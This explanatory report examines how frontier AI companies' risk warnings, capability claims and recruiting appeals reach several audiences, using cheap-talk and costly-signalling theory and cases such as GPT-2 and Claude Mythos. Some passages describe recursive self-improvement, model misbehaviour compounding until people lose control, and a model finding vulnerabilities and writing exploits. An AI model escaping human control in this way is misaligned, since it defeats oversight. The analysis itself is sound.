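# How AI Companies Speak to Several Audiences at Once: Risk Warnings, Capability Claims and Recruiting Appeals

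## Who listens when an AI company speaks, and what does each audience decide?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta and Microsoft build models alongside much older businesses, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Nvidia matters here mainly as a supplier. It sells the chips that most of the others use to train their models, so it also has a large stake in what people believe about AI.

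The leaders of AI companies publish essays, give interviews and testify to legislatures, and they cannot choose who hears them. An essay about the dangers of the next model reaches both fund managers deciding whether to buy shares and senators drafting bills. Each of these groups is an audience, meaning a group whose decisions depend on what it believes about the company.

A risk warning is a public statement that the company's own technology, or AI in general, could cause serious harm. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do or how fast models are improving. A recruiting appeal tries to persuade people to join the company or stay there, whether by pay, interesting work or moral purpose. One document can do all three. Companies also offer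 reassurance, which can serve their interests just as alarm can. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, a view that suits Nvidia's business of selling AI chips.

This report often refers to two kinds of formal document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A prospectus is the legal document (Form S-1 in the United States) that a company gives investors before first selling shares to the public.

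### What each audience can give or refuse

The safety community here means the researchers, funders, forum writers and advocates who work on preventing catastrophic harm from AI. Some of them work inside the labs, so they are also staff.

| Audience | What it decides | What the company wants from it | What helps | What hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to put in money, and at what price | Capital for chips and data centres | Signs that models are improving fast and that customers will pay | A promise to stop or slow down; doubts about growth |
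| Lawmakers and officials | What rules to impose, which models to restrict, whom to hire as a contractor | Tolerable rules and government business | Frankness about risk with a workable proposal attached; talk of national advantage | A warning so grave that officials restrict the company itself |
| Job candidates and staff | Where to work and when to leave | Scarce researchers and engineers | Work at the frontier, valuable shares, a purpose they respect | Signs that the company has fallen behind or dropped its purpose |
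| The safety community | Whether to trust, join, advise or attack the company | Expertise, recruits and a good name | Published test results, admitted failures, commitments that cost something | Softened commitments; haste |
| Customers | Which model to use, and how much | Growing, dependable use | Better performance, reliability, lower prices | Hints that the product is unsafe or that the company may withdraw it |
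| The public | Whether to use AI, accept it nearby and vote against it | Users and political patience | Useful products, visible restraint | Talk of lost jobs or lost control |

These audiences want conflicting things, so they can hear the same statement differently. When a company says "Our next model may be too powerful to control," an investor hears a capability claim, a safety researcher hears an admission of risk, and a cautious corporate customer may hear a reason to wait.

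### How much money and talent is at stake

Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November 2026 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the company's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, which is less than that year's obligations, and the company also has to pay salaries. So it has to keep growing or raising money, and probably both.

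Anthropic's customers have promised much less, though the company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, so a customer who loses confidence can hurt the company within weeks.

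Investors have so far given Anthropic the money it needed. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) described the largest stock-market debut on record. Including a private share sale, the total came to about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought shares in the private sale, so two of Anthropic's competitors and one of its chip suppliers now also listen to it as shareholders. The share price rose from about $82 to above $110 in one week around the start of December, while the company was joining a large-company stock index. The rise added something like half a trillion dollars to the company's market value.

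OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its operating loss was about 24 times Anthropic's, though EconoTimes cautioned that the two companies' accounting differs. Even Alphabet, which has an enormous advertising business, set out in early June to sell $80 billion in shares to help pay for AI infrastructure (Miami Herald, *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B*).

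The value of skilled staff is harder to measure. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. That figure is an average across all employees and doesn't directly measure what a leading researcher earns, but it gives some idea of why a lab would try very hard to keep one.

### A fortnight in early summer

Events in late May and early June 2026 involved all six audiences at once. On 28 May Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, and boasted that it was better than its predecessors at coding and other professional work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. Three days later it published a long essay on AI systems that build their own successors.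 On 8 June OpenAI published an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and disclosed a confidential draft prospectus of its own. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent* (2026). According to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026), OpenAI had also released its most powerful model yet within the same two weeks, and both companies were offering free tools to software developers.

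Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its successor without human help. The company wrote that this had not happened and might never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. As evidence, it gave internal figures. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May. In a standard test of making a small training program run faster, Claude's speedup had risen from roughly threefold to 52-fold in under a year. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warned that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

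The company hedged its proposed response. It said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that it expected to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one lab alone would do little except change who was in front. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, also wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They spent most of their essay on benefits, beginning with what electricity did for rural America.

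Journalists made both messages stronger, and most of the public will have seen the journalists' versions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described Anthropic as "urging an industrywide pause", but the company had asked for the option of one. The news agency AFP, in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, reported that OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki had written that by then AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research in tandem with its own researchers.

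The notice of 1 June gave investors no information about Claude's performance. It was only a few sentences long and included a statement that it was not an offer to sell shares. The essay of 4 June had thousands of words on Claude's performance, from which an investor could conclude that the company's main product was improving quickly and speeding up the company's own work. The talk of a pause need not have worried that investor much, because the pause depended on rivals in several countries stopping too.

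Customers could treat the same figures as a product demonstration. Anthropic wrote that in April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A job candidate would find the essay more mixed. It offers the prospect of directing far more research than one person could do before, and it describes judgement about which problems matter as the advantage people still have. But it also quotes an employee who, on days when everything works well, "can't help but think nothing I do matters".

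The essay gave lawmakers a problem to address, and Anthropic planned to engage them about self-improving AI in the following months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). But officials decide for themselves how to respond to a powerful technology. Soon after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounted. That account does not show that the essay caused the order, but it does show what officials can do to a company whose models they consider dangerous.

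The safety community cared most about the condition attached to the pause. The Star noted that in February Anthropic had revised its guidelines to separate the limits it would keep on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt but would not commit to alone. The conditional pause fits that pattern. A sympathetic reader can find it sensible, but the protest movement Stop AI called such commitments empty words. There was a related disagreement about a model that Anthropic had described but not released. The podcast host Rob Wiblin saw holding it back as a real sacrifice of revenue. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Wiblin had not considered the simpler possibility that the model was not ready and the announcement was building excitement before a share sale.

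### The charge of "pre-IPO marketing"

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, put the suspicion most bluntly when he told AFP that both labs' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) People often quote the phrase without the rest of the sentence, in which Marcus said the purpose was to answer a public backlash against AI. On that reading, the labs were trying to calm the public before a listing, not impress investors with dangerous-sounding technology. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, saw lawmakers as the audience when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to turn them against its competitors.

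The timing fits what Marcus said, and so does a change in OpenAI's message. In October 2025 the company was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June it was talking about people and machines working together, and The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out the retreat. OpenAI weakened its boldest forecast on the day it disclosed its filing, which is more likely if it was worried about public hostility than if it only wanted to impress investors.

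However, the ideas were older than the share sales. AFP itself observed that OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international authority with power to limit the growth of AI capability. Anthropic said it published its essay because governments and outsiders needed time to prepare, and the essay contains admissions that a pure advertisement would leave out. For example, Anthropic reports that engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A shrewd advertiser might also include a few admissions to make the rest more believable, so readers cannot tell from the text alone why Anthropic included them.

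### Interest, sincerity and accuracy

One problem with the word "marketing" is that it conflates whether a statement serves the speaker's interests, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it is true. Any combination is possible. A lab may gain from a warning that its leaders believe, whether or not the warning is correct. Someone may even repeat a warning they don't believe, for money, and turn out to be right.

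If Marcus were entirely right about the motive, the talk of a slowdown would have served the companies, and we would have some reason to doubt that they meant it. We still couldn't infer from their motive whether AI systems will come to build their successors, or whether people could control the result. Those are questions about machine learning, and some of the evidence on them comes from outside the labs. METR, a research organisation, tests how long a task AI models can complete, and it found that one Anthropic model could work for at least 16 hours. Anthropic cited that finding, but its accuracy doesn't depend on what the company hoped to gain by repeating it.

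It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat sincere fear as proof of danger. Someone who has met the people at a lab and found them plainly frightened has learned something about their sincerity, but frightened people can misjudge a danger, and so can relaxed ones. If Huang really never worried about AI, that would not settle whether it is safe.

Each question also calls for its own kind of evidence. Judging interest means asking what each audience would do on hearing the statement and who would profit. Judging sincerity means looking at what the speaker said before there was money in it, says in private, or does when acting on the belief requires a sacrifice, though even these may not reveal it. Accuracy can be judged from tests, track records and arguments that anyone can check. Some complaints fall outside these three questions. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging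 app Signal, told AFP that the real danger lies in the present, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Her complaint is about where the companies direct attention, and it could be fair even if everything they said about the future were honest and correct.

A company's self-interest still affects how much weight a listener should give its warning. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, hearing it should hardly change anyone's mind, even though the danger may be real. Whether a company would do that depends partly on who else is listening, and economists have a formal theory of this problem.

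## When can a statement made to several audiences at once be believed?

A public statement can be credible even when the speaker has a reason to mislead each audience separately. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that two incentives to lie can cancel out when both audiences hear the same statement. Suppose a company gains when investors think its AI is dangerously powerful and loses when regulators think so. If it publicly exaggerates the danger, its gain with investors may be offset by its loss with regulators.

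Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can check or enforce. Much of what AI executives tell the public is close to cheap talk, because nobody can yet test a forecast about the models of 2030. A listener can still learn something from cheap talk if the speaker's incentives are right, and the model describes when they are.

### Two states, one speaker, two listeners

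In the model, the world is in one of two states, and only the speaker knows which. The two listeners know how likely each state is. The speaker makes a claim, and each listener then picks one of two actions, one that is right for her in state 1 and one that is right for her in state 2. Neither listener cares what the other does, but the speaker cares what both do.

If the first listener acts on a correct belief, the speaker receives v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2. If she acts on a wrong belief, the speaker receives nothing from her. The payoffs w1 and w2 work the same way for the second listener. The speaker therefore wants a listener to be right when the payoff is positive and wrong when it is negative.

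Honest talk is possible only if the speaker would not gain by lying to listeners who believe whatever they hear. In private with the first listener, the speaker earns v1 in state 1 or v2 in state 2 by telling the truth, and zero by lying, so honest talk requires v1 and v2 both to be at least zero. With the second listener, it requires the same of w1 and w2. In public, both listeners hear and believe the same message, so telling the truth earns v1 + w1 in state 1 and v2 + w2 in state 2, while lying still earns zero. Honest public talk is possible only if both sums are at least zero. If either sum is negative, listeners who understand the speaker's incentives ignore the claim and act on the odds they started with.

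### A dangerous model or an ordinary one

In state 1 the model is dangerously capable, and in state 2 it is ordinary. The payoffs below are this report's own illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Investors reward powerful models, so v = (3, −2). Compared with fooling them, the company gains 3 if they recognise a powerful model and loses 2 if they recognise an ordinary one. If it spoke only to investors, it would always claim that its model was powerful. The company also fears the regulator's rules, so w = (−2, 3), and if it spoke only to the regulator, it would always claim that the model was ordinary. Neither private claim would be credible. In public, the company has to tell both audiences the same thing. If the model is powerful, saying so gains 3 with investors and loses 2 with the regulator. If it is ordinary, saying so loses 2 with investors and gains 3 with the regulator.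 Either way, the company gains 1 overall by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons called this mutual discipline: the speaker would mislead either audience in private but can be believed when addressing both in public.

Now suppose the rules would hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself. It welcomes the regulator's alarm, so w = (1, −1) and the sums become 4 and −3. A company with an ordinary model would lose 3 by admitting it, so it issues the same warning as a company with a dangerous one, and the warning carries no information. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to turn lawmakers against its competitors, he was in effect claiming that it has payoffs like these. Whether AI rules do fall harder on rivals is a factual question that can't be settled with a model.

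A company isn't always honest when its audiences pull in opposite directions. Suppose that by looking dangerous it gains 3 with investors and loses 2 with the regulator, whatever the truth. Then v = (3, −3) and w = (−2, 2), the sums are 1 and −1, and the company always claims danger. In the first example, the company was honest because the amounts depended on the truth. With investors, it gained 3 by looking dangerous if the claim was true and only 2 if it was false, perhaps because investors who buy on a false claim find out when the product disappoints. With the regulator, it lost 2 if the claim was true and 3 if it was false, perhaps because a company with an ordinary product has less money to pay for strict compliance.

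In general, a company's public claim to be dangerous can be believed only if looking dangerous benefits the company on balance when it is dangerous and harms it on balance when it isn't. This condition is hard to meet. Farrell and Gibbons mentioned a firm that wants bond-raters to think it rich and its union to think it poor, and they said only that its public claims may be credible.

### What a second listener can do

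The model has five possible outcomes. The payoffs in the table are again illustrative.

| Case | v | w | Sums | Honest in private? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 3, 3 | With both listeners | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | 4, 2 | With the first only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 1, 1 | With neither | Yes |
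| Subversion | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 3, −1 | With the first only | No |
| No communication | (3, −2) | (1, −1) | 4, −3 | With neither | No |

One-sided discipline and subversion can arise in the same business. Farrell and Gibbons described a firm that can speak honestly to its investors but would always try to scare a rival out of entering its market. If the firm cares more about raising money, it tells the truth in public, and the rival learns it too. If it cares more about keeping the rival out, investors can't rely on its public statements either. AI companies are in this position whenever they describe an unreleased model, because their competitors also read the announcement.

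Subversion is also an argument for confidentiality. A referee may write a franker letter of recommendation if the candidate will never read it. Similarly, a lab might tell a government testing body about a weakness that it would never describe in front of its customers. If the speaker would be honest with each listener in private, speaking to both in public doesn't undermine that honesty, because lying to either one gains the speaker nothing, so lying to both gains nothing in total.

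*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) lets the truth lie anywhere on a scale, which fits most real statements better than a choice between "dangerous" and "ordinary". A speaker can therefore be informative without being exact. How informative depends on each listener's bias, which is how far, and in which direction, her preferred response to the facts differs from the one the speaker would like. If the speaker weighs both listeners equally, public talk is as informative as a conversation with one listener whose bias is the average of the two. Biases of the same size in opposite directions then cancel out, so the speaker can reveal everything.

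A lab that wants both its investors and its customers to overrate its model doesn't become more believable by addressing them together, because it has the same reason to exaggerate to both. Whether a statement can be believed therefore depends partly on which audiences it reaches, and reaching many listeners isn't enough to make it credible.

Goltsman and Pavlov also found that a speaker can often convey more by combining public and private messages than by using either alone. The public message commits the speaker to one story, and the private ones add detail for each listener. A lab that publishes an essay and then briefs officials is combining the two, though it may not do so effectively.

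### When it pays to be vague

Even when honest public talk is possible, the model always has an outcome in which everyone ignores the speaker, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Gibbons thought that the honest outcome would usually occur anyway. The speaker could point out that he has a reason to make his claim only if it is true, and the listeners could not rebut this.

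They identified an exception they called the "incoherent" case, in which two listeners who know the same odds would act differently if they heard nothing more. In their example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion, and each thinks her chances are good enough to stay. If the boss says who will get the job, the other candidate leaves, so a boss who wants to keep both doesn't reveal the choice.

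The AI company above can do the same. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a dangerously capable model at 40%. An investor who cares twice as much about catching a winner as about avoiding a dud will buy at any chance above one in three. A regulator who thinks needless rules are as bad as missing ones will wait until the chance passes one half. If the company stays vague, investors treat its model as powerful and the regulator treats it as ordinary. With the payoffs from the mutual discipline example, the company earns 3 whether or not the model is dangerously capable, compared with 1 if it tells the truth.

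In this case, the company avoids making a public statement because it would be credible. Farrell and Gibbons expected such a speaker to refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make meaningless statements in private. A public warning that future models "could pose serious risks", with no date, probability or named model, can work as well as silence because each audience can keep its existing assumptions.

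### What happened in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to one player, the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. The receiver then chose an action, and both players earned points that they later exchanged for cash. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in threes, with one sender and two receivers who saw the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a second receiver.

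The mutual discipline game gave the clearest result. When senders addressed each receiver privately, they told the truth 43% of the time to one and 63% to the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had to address both receivers at once, they told the truth 94% of the time. Across the five cases, senders behaved as predicted in all ten comparisons between a private game and its public version.

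Receivers did so in eight. In one of the two exceptions, they moved in the right direction, but by too little to rule out chance. The other exception was in the one-sided discipline game, where one receiver's interests were directly opposed to the sender's. The sender had more to gain from being honest with the other receiver and told the truth 92% of the time, but the receiver with opposed interests followed the message only 17% of the time. These students seem to have focused on their own conflict with the sender and partly ignored the other receiver. A regulator who distrusts a lab could make the same mistake and dismiss a statement that was honest because investors were also listening.

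Receivers also made the opposite mistake, believing the sender more than 80% of the time in the private halves of the mutual discipline game, although the messages were little more informative than a coin toss. Battaglini and Makarov suggested that the conflict was harder to spot there because it existed in only one of the two states. Mistakes in the three-person games became less common with practice.

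The students could see the sender's exact payoffs on screen, which no audience of an AI company can do. Anyone judging a lab's warning has to guess what the lab stands to gain or lose, and the lab has reasons to influence that guess. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of speakers more than it supports confidence that listeners can judge what they are told.

### What the model leaves out

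Farrell and Gibbons set reputation aside in a footnote. A speaker who expects to meet the same listeners again may tell the truth even when a lie would bring an immediate benefit. Frontier labs return to the same investors and officials year after year, so they can probably be more honest than their model implies. But reputation helps only if listeners eventually find out who was right, and some predictions about AI can't be checked for many years.

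The model also has one speaker with one set of payoffs, but a company speaks through its chief executive, lobbyists, salespeople, directors, and researchers with their own social media accounts. These people want different things and may sincerely disagree. If a lab's researchers sound frightened and its salespeople sound thrilled, that may be a strategy, or it may just be ordinary disagreement in an organization of thousands of people.

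The model also assumes that the speaker knows the truth, but no AI company knows for certain how dangerous its next system will be. So even when the conditions for honest talk hold, listeners learn only what the company believes.

Finally, some corporate statements cost money to make. Farrell and Gibbons gave the example of a firm choosing between accounting methods during inflation. One method shows higher profits, which pleases investors, but also brings a higher tax bill. That tax is a direct cost of the claim, whether or not the tax authority believes it. Such a claim can persuade where cheap talk fails, provided that a company that didn't mean it would refuse to pay.

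### Paying to be believed

A costly signal is a statement or action that makes the speaker lose something valuable, or would do so if the speaker went back on it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI. It used four kinds of signal from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorted signals between states by when the loss occurs and whether it depends on what happens afterwards.

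A commitment that ties the speaker's hands carries a penalty only if the speaker breaks it. Anthropic's published safety pledge was a commitment of this kind, and the company drew public criticism when it rewrote the pledge in February 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that all the labs give in to their incentives but that Anthropic stood out because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". The criticism didn't prevent a record share sale later that year, so the pledge was a fairly weak constraint.

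A sunk cost is one the speaker can't recover once it is incurred, such as the work of testing a model and documenting its dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* says that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release and gave access only to selected partners.

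Instalment costs are incurred over time. Withholding a finished product is an example, because the company loses more revenue each month it doesn't sell it. The weakness, as Quek pointed out, is that a speaker may stop incurring these costs. Critics say Anthropic did so. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays their complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave the impression they would release only "second-best" models and then released Claude 3 Opus.

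Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the speaker can recover them by following through. CSET's example was investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay researchers for such work. If it makes their products more reliable, revenue from customers may eventually cover the cost, but a lab that drops the work loses what it spent.

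In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a speaker more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments were about threats and promises between governments, so the result may not apply to companies. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautioned that businesses may see costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional.

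Outsiders also have trouble judging how much a company gives up. If Anthropic held a model back because it wasn't ready, as some suspect, the company gave up nothing by waiting. A lab with no concern for safety would have done the same, so the delay would be no evidence of good faith.

### The report that angered Sam Altman

*Decoding Intentions* compared how two labs had released their chatbots. OpenAI published a frank system card alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers interested in the model's risks received it well. The card was less effective as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had launched ChatGPT four months earlier with much less published testing. ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a fast track through its own safety and ethics reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back Claude until another company offered a similar product.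 The report classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and said the delay had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

Helen Toner, a co-author of the report, worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. Altman complained to her about the report because he thought it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company, according to Futurism, which cited a *New York Times* account of an email he wrote. Toner had written the report as a researcher for policymakers, but Altman was worried that a regulator would read it as criticism from one of OpenAI's own directors.

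The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, citing *The New Yorker*, reported that Altman then set directors against one another to force Toner off the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported that Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified in that lawsuit that Altman had misled a fellow director about whether she wanted Toner removed. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the question in that case was whether the company had betrayed its charitable mission.

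The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. During talks about his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). He was back within days, after staff threatened to leave en masse, and Toner resigned. In a May 2024 interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty.

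It is not clear how much the paper mattered. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), called it a pretext. According to Gwern, hardly anyone had read the offending page, and Altman wanted Toner removed because that would give him a board majority for long enough to appoint friendly directors.

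## Do warnings of danger work as advertising?

If investors reward powerful AI, a warning about what a model could do may also raise the value of the company that built it. The argument is that a system that could break into the world's computers, or end humanity, must be very capable, and so can do work that people will pay for. On this reasoning, anyone who believes the warning should be willing to pay more for the product or for shares in its maker.

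Critics have argued for years that warnings of danger work as advertising. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing". He thought businesses and schools would fear being left behind if they heard how powerful AI was. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, summarized the companies' sales pitch in a subtitle: if we can destroy the world, "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund".

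Many people trace the idea that warnings of danger work as advertising to Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech who studies technology and society. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his word "criti-hype" to AI doom. Vinsel's 2021 essay was mainly about academics and journalists who take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into warnings. For example, a critic who says a firm's algorithms control people's minds has accepted the firm's account of how good its algorithms are. AI differs from the cases he mainly described because the companies issue the warnings themselves.

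A related charge is that the warnings distract from existing harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasted AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argued that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to make discrimination and deepfakes look small by comparison. That could benefit a company without impressing investors, so evidence that the warnings distract isn't necessarily evidence that they work as advertising.

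### Why danger might sell

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares the labs to a truck maker. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickups might burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious rivals exist. The comparison is imperfect because a truck that catches fire has a defect unrelated to how much it can carry, whereas the skill that lets an AI model break into computers makes it both dangerous and useful.

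A nuclear reactor is a better comparison, since the same reaction produces both its danger and its output. Yet the nuclear industry has always played down the risk, as Kayser-Bril pointed out. One possible reason is that everyone already knows what a reactor produces and what electricity is worth. Nobody knows what AI will be worth, so a sign of its power can still affect how much investors think an AI company is worth. If that explanation is right, warnings should become less useful as advertising once investors can judge a lab by its revenue.

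Warnings of danger can work as advertising even when they are sincere. People who expect AI to be overwhelmingly powerful are more likely to start AI companies, and investors who agree with them are more likely to fund those companies. Sincere warnings can then spread because they attract money, without any executive planning it. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode sees both engineers spooked by their own creations and executives who market the fear, and a company could easily employ both.

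Warnings should increase sales most when the danger is specific and the company sells protection from it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made this point about cybersecurity at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, asking, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?", as quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In January he had complained on a podcast that talk of doom was frightening people away from investing in AI, according to TechSpot. Fear could attract buyers of security software while putting off investors in AI. But both complaints, like Huang's earlier reassurance, serve the interests of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

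### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. The company published a paper and a small version, but held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and called it an experiment.

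OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, a group at Cornell found that readers rated text from the full model as only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a model had by then had more than two months to try, because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

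OpenAI seems to have overestimated the immediate danger. Machine-written spam did become common a few years later, with better models, so the worry was perhaps only premature. There is less evidence that the warning was advertising. OpenAI had no commercial product in February 2019, and an advertiser wouldn't usually express doubt about its own announcement. But OpenAI did need money. It set up a for-profit arm that March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

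### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI.

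Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most were sincerely worried, but he saw two ways the statement served the industry. It reinforced the idea that AI had enormous potential, and it directed attention to a threat that was cheap to address. He expected action on extinction to mean vague white papers and workshops, whereas fixing biased or false output would be expensive. Kayser-Bril noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement in a speech that September and praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds later.

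The statement was weak advertising because it named no company or product, so any benefit went to the whole industry, including firms that hadn't signed. Meta stood to gain as much as OpenAI, even though its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed such fears. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and most of the academics who signed had no AI model to sell. Their signatures make it hard to explain the statement as a sales campaign, but the executives who signed may have had their own reasons.

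Calo also thought the risk itself was low, because he saw no obvious path from systems that predict the next word to systems with hostile intent. The signatories' motives don't affect whether he was right about the risk.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Amodei directed research at OpenAI and Jack Clark ran its policy team when the company held back GPT-2. Both later co-founded Anthropic, which held back Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because of its hacking abilities.

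In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, or flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a larger jump in exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. The company's previous best model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

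Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Altman called some of the safety concerns real, but likened the launch to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. He was wrong about who was paying, at least at first, because Anthropic was covering the cost of that use. But free trials are a common way to win customers, and Anthropic had already set the price that participants would pay afterwards.

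Outsiders couldn't check most of the findings because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the problem and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a report, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed since April. Until then, readers have to trust that the report is important.

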